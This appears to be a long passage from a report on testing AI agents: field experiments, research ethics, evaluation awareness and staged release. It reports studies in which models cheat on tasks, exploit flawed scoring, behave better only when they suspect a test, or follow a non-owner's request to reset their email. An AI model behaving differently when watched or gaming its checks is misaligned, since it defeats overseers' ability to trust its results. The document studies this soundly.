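The largest experiment of this kind on an AI agent took place in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff there for American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, and a computer randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. PSG itself decided that about 60% would go to an AI interviewer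 and 20% to a human recruiter, while the remaining 20% could choose between the two.

Applicants in the AI and human groups got the same email, in which a named recruiter invited them to book an interview call. Those in the AI group learned who would interview them only when the call began and the agent introduced itself as Anna, an AI recruiter. It explained that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the decision. That is more than Luna told some of its applicants in San Francisco. But neither the email nor Anna's opening script mentions a study, so applicants did not learn that they had been assigned to an AI at random.

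The interviews covered up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

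For every thousand applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in work a month later. In a survey, 48% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13% had predicted that they would raise it.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result mainly to better information. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for the recruiters, and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predict an offer. This is plausible, but recruiters in the comparison group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. Recruiters may be kinder to a weak applicant when they haven't spent their own time on the interview. AI interviews also took place sooner, which matters when applicants are talking to several companies. A company deciding whether to buy the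 system needs to know only its overall effect. But to isolate the AI's skill as an interviewer, the experiment would have needed another group, in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by their colleagues.

One month is also a short time in which to judge a hiring decision. In a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes this result as narrower than the others.

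#### What applicants preferred

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, but this overstates how much they liked the idea of talking to one. The choice page offered an AI call at their convenience but a human interview only when a recruiter was free, and many people would accept an AI interviewer to avoid waiting. Anyone who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked them again to choose. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on both tests than those who chose a person.

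Applicants in the AI and human groups were about equally willing to recommend the company. Those in the AI group found the interaction less natural, but 3.3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those who spoke to a recruiter. Only 14% of recipients completed the survey, so it may have missed the most annoyed applicants. The transcripts are a better guide to annoyance. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

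#### What the random draw cost

If the human group had received job offers at the AI group's rate, about 140 more people in it would have got one. A random draw that the applicants knew nothing about therefore affected their chances of a job. Nobody could have told them beforehand which group would do better, and most guesses would have been wrong.

The University of Chicago's review board approved the experiment on 7 January 2025, two months before it began, according to its registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). PSG had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, but it controlled the data, and the researchers' advance plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), committed them to stop collecting data if the company withdrew access. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist and renewed the research partnership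 for five years, both of which he disclosed. These ties cast little doubt on simple counts of job offers, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment at a second company.

Other tasks may suit AI less well. Jabarian and Henkel cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were worse than people at collecting debts by phone. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) used a natural field experiment to study interviews with no interviewer, where applicants submit their answers through an online platform.

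### The case for not asking

John List, who helped devise the scale from laboratory to field, defended experiments without consent in *Informed consent in social science*, a 2008 letter to the journal Science. People behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, so some questions become impossible to study if consent is required. For example, an employer who has agreed to a study of racial discrimination will presumably avoid discriminating while the study runs.

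Asking for consent also changes who takes part. People who are short of time or have a lot to hide are more likely to refuse, and the researcher then learns only about those who agreed. METR had a related problem when it repeated its programming experiment with newer tools. Some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the sample lost some of the tasks where AI was likely to help most.

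Even when a research question is useful, List leaves it to review boards to weigh whether the research will harm anyone and how much it will benefit others, and to check that subjects entered the setting by choice and are treated fairly. The Common Rule also lets boards waive consent in some cases. In a June 2026 *Nature* article, discussed in Conversable Economist's *The Generalizability Problem* (2026), List urged scientists to study people as they go about their lives, because results from small studies often fail to hold elsewhere.

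His argument is strong for studies of discrimination but weaker for AI interviews. Applicants had nothing to hide, and those in the AI group knew they were talking to an AI. Telling everyone that PSG was comparing two kinds of interview might have made some people feel unlucky and try less hard, which could have distorted a difference of one percentage point. But PSG could have told applicants afterwards without affecting their interviews.

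A 2011 essay in The American Prospect argues against covert experiments. Researchers who work through a government or a company can directly change people's lives, sometimes for the worse, and this is much harder to justify without consent. The essay contrasts this with studies that researchers run themselves, where asking for consent is easier. By this reasoning, the case for secrecy should weaken as the possible harm grows, no matter how good the data are.

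### Applications from people who do not exist

The standard way to measure discrimination in hiring is to send employers invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 such applications in response to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Applications with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers than those with black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a difference in qualifications could not explain the gap.

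The employers never agreed to take part, and they spent time on people they could not hire. Each employer loses very little time, but the total can be large. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. If each took a minute to read, the companies' staff spent about 1,400 hours on them. Real applicants can lose out too, if an invented applicant is offered an interview slot and the researchers are slow to decline it.

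Most people would probably accept employers losing time to invented applications so that researchers can measure discrimination. Employers invite applications when they advertise, and no survey would get them to admit to discrimination they may not even be aware of. Their rejections would also reveal nothing if they knew the applications were invented. Andon Labs' suppliers lost time to messages from a test too, but Andon Labs could have told them that an AI was placing the orders and still learned how well it managed stock.

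### Cutting off the water in Nairobi

Covert experiments look different when subjects can lose something they need. In Nairobi's informal settlements, several households often share a compound with one tap. The city's water utility had connected many compounds on credit. The property owner signed the contract and owed the monthly payments. Nearly all tenants paid for water as part of their rent. By 2018 owners were paying less than half of what they owed.

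In *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020) tested two ways for the city's water utility to collect more of its bills. In the first, utility staff visited tenants and encouraged them to get the owner to pay, which had no effect. In the second, the utility threatened to disconnect compounds that were far behind on their bills.

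The researchers randomised the threat in two steps to find out whether neighbours would also start paying. They grouped 3,253 accounts into 147 clusters of streets and picked 73 clusters at random. They then randomly selected 327 of the 649 compounds in those clusters that had large enough debts. The utility delivered notices to 299 of the 327, giving them two weeks to respond and a number to call to dispute the bill or arrange payment. It eventually cut off 96 compounds. The other 996 heavily indebted compounds in the study were exempt until the study ended.

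The notices led more owners to pay, but the neighbours did not pay more. Among owners who lived elsewhere, 11.5% of the comparison group made a payment within a month, and a notice raised that share by about 25 percentage points. Nine months later, the researchers found no sign that tenants in the threatened compounds had worse access to water or worse mental well-being.

This is weak evidence that the disconnections did no harm. Most of the disconnected compounds got their water back after the owner agreed to a payment plan, so a survey at nine months could easily miss hardship that lasted a few weeks. The survey results were also averaged over every compound selected for a notice, and fewer than a third of those were disconnected.

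#### The protest

The first version of the paper appeared in the summer of 2020, and the experiment drew anger on Twitter. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* reported that some compounds had been without water and sewerage for up to nine months. About three-quarters of the disconnected compounds had tenants. If these compounds were typical, roughly 350 tenant households lost their piped water because the owners had not paid their bills. The tenants could still buy water from kiosks and private sellers, or pay the owner's bill themselves.

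Critics also questioned whether the owners owed the money. Africa Is a Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023) reports that the utility often supplied salty water, or none for months, and still demanded payment. "You pay for air," one resident said. Coville and colleagues' data partly support this criticism. In 2018 only 40% of compounds in one settlement had received piped water in the previous week, and about half of non-paying owners blamed poor service. The researchers reply that service quality explains less of the non-payment than owners claimed.

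Two review boards had overseen the study, one at Maseno University in Kenya and one at the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), according to IPA's *IRB Statement on Nairobi Water* (2020). IPA's board first approved the project in December 2013 and received an amendment in June 2018, a few months before the notices went out.

#### The researchers' reply

Three of the researchers answered that the study had changed only which households received the notices, not the utility's disconnection practices, and that the utility was already planning to disconnect more people. New Frame, a South African news site, found it unclear whether it had such plans. The abstract of the first version, *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* (2020), describes utilities in general as reluctant to disconnect people for fear of the political consequences, which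 does not support the researchers' claim.

*Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, an ethical analysis of the study, separates two standards that the study's defenders tend to confuse. The first compares the tenants' treatment with the written policy. By that standard the study was lenient, because the contracts allowed the utility to disconnect 82% of owners. The second compares their treatment with what would have happened without the study, and the utility had enforced its policy only sporadically.

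As a measure of actual practice, the revised paper reports that 8% of compounds in two settlements outside the study were without service in October 2018. The experiment disconnected 2.9% of its sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8% includes every compound the utility had ever cut off and not reconnected, while the 2.9% counts only new disconnections during the experiment. In the study area, 28 of the 327 compounds selected for a notice already had no service. The comparison therefore can't show that the study spared anyone, although it does show that the utility disconnected people without researchers' help.

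### The structured ethics appendix

Economics papers usually dealt with such questions by printing a review board's approval number. Asiedu, Karlan and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Call for Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers* that this is not enough, because boards examine a narrow set of issues and focus on participants. They propose that every paper based on new data include short answers to nine questions. The right-hand column of the table applies these questions to the interview and water experiments.

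| Topic | What researchers should explain | What it would bring up |
|---|---|---|
| Equipoise and scarcity | Whether it was uncertain which group would do better and, if not, why some people went without | Recruiters disagreed about AI interviews; no tenant would prefer a disconnection |
| Researchers' role | Whether they had power over the programme, and what they told people | PSG set the group sizes; Nairobi's utility asked the researchers for help |
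| Harm from the programme | Risks to participants and to anyone else | A failed call could cost someone a job; a landlord's debt could cost tenants their water |
| Harm from the research | Privacy, consent, the effects of random assignment, risks to field staff | PSG gave the researchers interview transcripts |
| Conflicts of interest | Money, or a public reputation that depends on the result | Jabarian's later post at PSG |
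| Intellectual freedom | Whether a contract limits what they may publish | PSG could cut off the data |
| Feedback | How participants will hear about the findings, or why they won't | Applicants might like to know that AI interviews led to more offers |
| Foreseeable misuse | Whether a powerful party could use the results against others | A utility could copy the threats and leave out the payment plans |
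| Other issues | Anything the other questions miss | Piped water was often off even for those who paid |

The idea of equipoise comes from medicine, where a trial is fair only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. Asiedu and colleagues adapt it to policy: there must be real uncertainty about which group will benefit more, and about whether either will do worse than under the best policy that is proven and affordable. They allow exceptions when the better option is scarce. In one of their examples, researchers gave about $400 to randomly chosen farmers. The money obviously helped, but there was not enough for everyone, and nobody knew which farmers had the strongest claim.

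Coville and colleagues say their study met this condition because nobody knew whether the benefits of enforcement would outweigh its harms. That is true of the policy as a whole, including its effects on people who might gain from a solvent utility, but much less true of the households in the experiment. If better finances improved the supply, exempt compounds would benefit too, without the risk of losing their water. Scarcity does not support the defence either, since the utility could have exempted everyone for a few more months.

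Asiedu and colleagues are less certain about the researchers' role. They argue that the ethics of the Nairobi study are the utility's responsibility if the researchers had no power over the programme. They concede that the line is hard to draw when a researcher only suggests what to test, and they ask researchers to be open about their influence and answer for it. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations*, a 2025 proposal, goes further, arguing that researchers who help design a programme share responsibility for any harm. It recommends that outside committees assess the risks. A committee could object before the programme starts, and researchers would not be left to judge themselves, as they are with an appendix.

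Asiedu and colleagues note that social scientists often treat a person's decision to use a service as sufficient consent. On this view, someone who accepts a loan has accepted its terms, even if the lender chose those terms at random, and PSG's applicants accepted an AI interview when they stayed on the line. That view covers the interview reasonably well, but not the use of their words as research data. It does not cover the tenants in Nairobi, who accepted nothing because the owner held the contract.

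Asiedu and colleagues deliberately leave the question of whether anyone was harmed out of the appendix. They want readers to judge the decisions without knowing the results, since a risky study can turn out well by luck. For the same reason, AISI's finding that its July 2026 test did no harm does not by itself show that the decision to run it was sound.

It is hard to measure how many journals have taken up the proposal. A University of Ghana page for the published version of *A call for structured ethics appendices in social science papers* lists 36 citations, which suggests some interest but doesn't show how many journals ask for an appendix. The 2021 revision of the Nairobi study discusses its ethics at length and cites the proposal, though by then the protest had given the researchers good reason to include such a discussion. Jabarian and Henkel's August 2025 paper has eleven appendices,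 including the full wording of its surveys and the instructions for its text analysis, but none on ethics. It gives the approval numbers and discloses funding and conflicts of interest, so a reader who searches for these details can answer some of the nine questions. The paper doesn't say what applicants will be told about the findings, which is another of the nine.

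## Which tests predict how an agent behaves in use

The applicants in the Philippine interview experiment were the same kind of people, seeking the same jobs, as those the AI interviewer would interview if the company kept using it. The results of a test this close to real use need little interpretation. Most agent tests are less like real use, so the tester has to argue that what happened in a simulated office or in one café will also happen elsewhere.

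Realism is some evidence that a test predicts how an agent will behave in use, but it isn't proof. Lifelike tests can still give bad forecasts, and even a crude test can rank two agents correctly. The best check is to write down what the test predicts before releasing the agent, then compare the prediction with what the agent does in use.

### What the field turns up

Customers of Andon Labs' office vending machines often behaved in ways that a designer of simulated customers would not have thought of. One customer asked an agent to put "trust" and "business" scores beside people's names in every message, and Andon Labs found that the agent then worked harder at raising the scores than at making a profit. Another agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Both agents had let customers redefine the job, a weakness that would matter in any business.

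Long use also shows whether an agent can reliably repeat a task it has done once. A shop manager may face fifty requests in a day, so an agent that handles 98% of requests correctly would make about one mistake a day. Vending-Bench's simulated year also leaves out the software updates and staff departures that a real shop has to cope with.

Events outside the sandbox can change a developer's risk assessment when its own tests have not. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, some of which had reached real organisations.

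Field deployments are a good way to discover faults, because one occurrence is enough to show that a fault is possible. It is much harder to estimate from them how often the fault will occur.

### Evaluation awareness

#### How researchers measure it

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each developer's family, the newest model scored highest.

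Small choices in test design can change these scores. In one experiment, every model that acted as judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, so including more of them can change the ranking. Choosing questions because they suit one model can lower another's score by as much as 0.08, and only 0.13 separates the best model from the worst. Li and colleagues correct for both problems, but they treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted.

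Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. But the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of them in its own tests and warns that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

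A third method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described real use or a test. Averaging the differences in activations between the paired prompts gave the researchers a direction they could use to score any new prompt as more or less test-like.

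The method separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models tested, scoring above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to prompts from an honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would contain one. The real and test prompts also differed in topic and length, so the signal may partly reflect an exam-like style. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test in a transcript is weak evidence that it didn't detect one.

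#### How often models recognise a test, and what they do about it

Ordinary tests are now very easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations and work sessions. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

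In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 also brought up on its own how its work was overseen. It did this in 62% to 76% of samples from OpenAI's tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% for real conversations.

Anthropic's figures for its latest models come closer to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a ten-point scale on which a score of six or more means that internal signals of awareness appear connected to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored six or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 10% to 15%, which counted only what the model wrote. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.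 This omission is serious because awareness has improved other models' behavior in some cases and worsened it in others.

Some agents behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the start of the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

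Fable 5.2 had also cheated very little in most of peralice's other traps. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws it could exploit. Its low rate of cheating on the traps was therefore a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

Experiments that change a model's internal signals also suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. Work by AISI and the research company Goodfire likewise found that open-weight models' safety scores are inflated when the models say they are being tested, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence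 through training of OLMo 3*.

Other models behave worse when they suspect a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that awareness of being tested can make a model comply more readily with harmful requests if they seem to have no real consequences. The same may have happened in the July 2026 cyber test, although AISI could not be certain how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The effect may also be small for some models. A 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff is titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, which would fit Fable 5.1 but not its successor.

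An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by taking a fixed amount off a safety score. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, even a strong ability to spot tests would not distort its results. To check this, researchers would have to compare its behaviour when it did and did not suspect a test, as peralice tried to do by adding one line.

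#### Whether a real shop escapes the problem

An agent running a real shop should be less likely to suspect a test, because it sees no exam questions or file called "solution.py". But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studied open-weight models in fictional workplaces, found that such suspicion depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. If that also holds for shops, Project Vend was less convincing to the agent than it appeared. The refrigerator and the customers were real, but the customers did things few shopkeepers encounter, such as ordering tungsten cubes and telling the agent it was a Soviet vending machine.

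Press coverage is another clue to an agent that it is in an experiment. An agent that searches the web for its shop's published opening hours may find articles about an experiment by a testing firm. Newer models may know about Claudius, Luna and Mona from their training data before they start running a shop. Andon Labs can't hide the articles or its own posts about the shops.

However, the agent would learn from those articles that outsiders read its messages and that its mistakes make news, which gives it a reason to behave well. It would also learn that the customers and staff are real, so a model in a well-known shop is less likely to mistake them for simulated people. That mistake may have contributed to the attacks in AISI's test. The more likely distortion is that the model behaves well because it has an audience. Misconduct in such a shop would therefore be strong evidence about the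 model, while good conduct would be much weaker evidence about what it does when nobody is watching.

Andon Labs could test whether Luna behaves differently when told that its decisions are under evaluation by giving it that message on randomly chosen days. But Luna keeps notes, so Monday's message could affect what it does on Tuesday. Andon Labs could avoid this by giving two copies of the agent the same recorded day and adding the message to only one.

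### How little a few quiet shops can rule out

Suppose, as an example, that none of the roughly 500 people who used Andon Labs' seven office machines came to serious harm. Andon Labs has not published a count of people seriously harmed.

The risk of harm may be above zero even if none of 500 customers is harmed. If each customer independently has a probability *p* of coming to harm, the chance that all *n* customers escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 500 customers, that is 0.6%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no harm would be less than one in twenty.

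The customers were not independent, though. Everyone at one machine dealt with the same agent, which had the same instructions and the same staff ready to step in. If one customer at a machine was safe, the next probably was too, so each extra customer there adds less information than a customer at another machine would. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of customers per machine and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two customers at the same machine.

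Here *m* is about 71. Nobody has measured *ρ*, so the value of 0.1 is a second assumption. The divisor is then about 8, and the 500 customers provide as much information as 62 independent ones. The upper limit rises to 3/62, or about 5%.

| Assumed correlation within a shop | Effective number of customers | Highest rate of serious harm that the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 293 | 1.0% |
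| 0.1 | 62 | 4.8% |

The true rate of harm could be far below 5% of customers, but seven shops without incident would not be enough to show it. More customers at the same seven machines would not help much, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective sample size could never exceed 70, however many customers there were. Andon Labs would need more shops, preferably with different agents and staff.

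Studying more shops still wouldn't fix the other weaknesses, one of which is that people keep rescuing the agents. Andon Labs found that a reminder about profit, from its staff or a well-meaning customer, often put an agent back on track. It also scheduled a daily message asking agents to reflect on their goals and actions. The results therefore are a fair guide for a business that would provide the same help, but too favourable for one that hopes to leave the agent alone. If testers recorded every rescue and what the agent was about to do, readers could judge how much difference the help made.

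Another weakness is that the agent under test keeps changing. Luna probably switched models within months of opening, and smaller changes may also matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI updated the instructions during those periods, which may account for some of the variation. The company could detect these shifts because it analysed about 1.3 million conversations. A café with fewer than ten purchases a day might not be able to tell whether a change to its agent's instructions caused a bad week.

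Customers also distort the results, in both directions. Office workers who try to trick an agent several times a day make it look less competent than it would in an ordinary shop. People who visit a café because they read about its AI manager buy coffee they might not have bought at an ordinary café, and may forgive mistakes that regular customers would not. Without a control group, testers can't tell which effect is larger.

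### Tests between the sandbox and the street

#### Simulated customers, checked against real ones

The digital bank Nubank uses an AI agent to handle customers' requests about their cards in Brazil. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions of the agent. The simulated customers wrote at least 200 words in 14.9% of their conversations, compared with only 0.1% for real customers. Experts who read 100 transcripts correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

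The simulation nevertheless ranked the best and worst of the four versions correctly, and swapped only the middle two. A simpler simulator, which did less to plan the conversations, gave last place to the version that did best with real customers. Four versions make a small test, since a random ranking would get both the best and the worst right one time in twelve. But the result suggests that simulated people can be useful even when they are unrealistic in obvious ways.

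Nubank then used simulations to develop a successor that could handle more kinds of request. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old one, and satisfaction rose sharply. This shows that the new agent was better than the old one, but not that the draft chosen through simulation was the best of the five, because the others were never tested with customers.

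Simulation was most clearly useful for choosing a new underlying model. The team tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one they chose did well on most measures, but on a measure of whether it had looked up the right information, it failed 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team reduced those failures before testing it with customers. In the live test, it raised the share of sessions without a request for human help by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. However, the simulator generated the replies from most of the bank's systems, so this kind of test can miss delays and faults in those systems.

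#### Replaying real work

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of invented customers. They cut off a conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each will occur in real use. After release, the same grading model counts them again in real use, so OpenAI can check the forecast.

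When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods cover, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher, usually within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, mainly because many rates had barely moved.

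One forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. Some of OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, and they can reduce those differences.

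Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. OpenAI tried replaying about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, with a second model imitating the tools' responses. To do this well, the second model needed the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from replayed ones. It mistook the replay for the real session 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model lacked these aids.

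A shop could do something similar with its own records, as Andon Labs did when it put the dismissal case to other models. It could give ten models the situation Mona faced on the morning of the "EMERGENCY" email and count how many write one too. The method works best for single decisions. Once a new agent writes a different email, the supplier's recorded answer no longer fits, and everything after that has to be simulated. Replays also miss very rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million of them.

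#### Live agents among consenting researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and nearly free control of isolated virtual machines. Over two weeks, 20 volunteer AI researchers talked to the agents, mostly in a private chat, and tried to make them fail.

One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting its whole email set-up instead, and after the researcher had approved this twice, it did so and lost access to its mail. The researcher was not Ash's owner and had no authority to approve the reset.

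The study describes eleven such cases and does not estimate how common they are. The conditions were also unusually risky, because several people could use the same agent, against the software's security advice. The agents rarely acted unless somebody asked them to, so the study is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if it had to keep a shop running by itself.

The study by Shapira and colleagues had much of what makes office shops informative, including inventive people and software with real powers, and those people had chosen to take part. Email was the main way the agents could reach anyone outside the study. The researchers first told the agents to email greetings to people in the laboratory, giving them only names. Some agents failed to find the right address, and a wrong guess could have reached an outsider. A list of permitted recipients would have prevented this with little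 effect on the experiment.

#### Staged release

A company can also widen an agent's use in steps and stop if something goes wrong. Nubank tested its agent on simulated customers, then in a live test with some real ones, before offering it to customers across Brazil. Anthropic restricts access by type of user. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5.1, and everyone else gets the same model with stricter safeguards, called Fable 5.1. The vetted users' experience is therefore only a partial guide to how the public version behaves.

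The rule of three helps a company decide how large each step of a rollout should be. If 1,000 independent customers use an agent and none comes to serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company that went straight from there to a million customers could not rule out harming 3,000 of them. Several intermediate steps would slow the rollout but reveal a rate that high much earlier in it.

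### The tests compared

Broadly, the further down the table a test is, the more of its risk falls on people outside the testing team.

| Kind of test | What it shows well | What it misses | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox evaluation | Differences between models under equal conditions; effects of a single change | Trouble that its designers did not imagine; behaviour when the model suspects no test | Almost nobody, unless the agent gets out |
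| Replay of real work | Rates of common faults in single decisions | Long chains of events; people's reactions; very rare harms | People whose records the tester uses, through loss of privacy |
| Live agents among consenting researchers | New kinds of failure, especially under attack | How often failures happen; ordinary users | The volunteers, and outsiders if email is open |
| Shop in a company office | Faults that build up over months; how an agent handles persuasion | Typical customers; performance without rescue | The operator's budget; staff who use the shop |
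| Staged release | Results with the agent's actual users | Harms too rare for the early stages | The first customers |
| Randomised field experiment | The difference that an AI makes compared with a person | Long-term effects, if the study is short; other workplaces | People in whichever group does worse |
| Shop or café open to the public | How an agent deals with staff, suppliers and officials | Causes, without a comparison shop; conduct away from publicity | Workers, applicants, customers, suppliers and officials |
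| Agents on the open internet | What an agent does with access to almost anyone | How often it would do so in ordinary use | Strangers who do not know about the test |

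## Ethics review boards and people who never agreed to take part

A university that wanted to study an AI manager by copying Andon Labs' Stockholm café would probably have to submit the plan to an institutional review board first. The board would have at least five members, including someone with no other tie to the university and someone whose main concerns lie outside science. Nobody with a conflicting interest in the project could help review it. Andon Labs could open its café without asking such a board, and this difference depends more on who funds the work than on what might happen to the café's workers.

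### Whom the Common Rule binds

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) reproduces the Common Rule, which covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports (usually with a grant) or otherwise regulates. The rule therefore doesn't normally cover research that a private company pays for itself, even when a university with a grant would need approval for the same work. Companies that test drugs have to follow similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, but neither exception covers a shop in San Francisco or a café in Stockholm.

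Many universities review all their research on people, whoever funds it, and many journals ask for evidence of review before they publish a study. A company that reports its findings on its own blog is subject to neither policy.

### Four questions in order

When the rule applies, a board or its office has to answer four questions, though the answer to any of the first three can make the rest unnecessary.

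The first question is whether the project is research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A laboratory that runs a café to learn how AI managers behave in general is probably doing research, while a café owner who installs an AI manager to save on wages is not.

The next question is whether the research has a human subject, the rule's term for a living person about whom an investigator obtains information. The investigator can do this by interacting with the person, or by changing the person's surroundings for the research, and then studying the result. Obtaining private information that identifies the person also counts. The words "about whom" exclude a surprising number of people. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop held by the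 HHS office that oversees the rule, includes an example from Daniel Nelson, who used to direct research protection at the Environmental Protection Agency. Scientists fit air monitors to tractors to learn what farmers breathe in. They record nothing about the farmers, so the study is about the tractors and the farmers are not subjects.

Research with human subjects may still be exempt, and two of the eight exemptions come close to what happens in a shop. The first covers surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour if the records don't identify anyone or if their disclosure couldn't reasonably damage the people in them. Identifiable, damaging records can also qualify if a board does a limited review of how the researchers will protect them. The second covers brief, harmless interventions, such as playing an online game, with adults who agreed beforehand.

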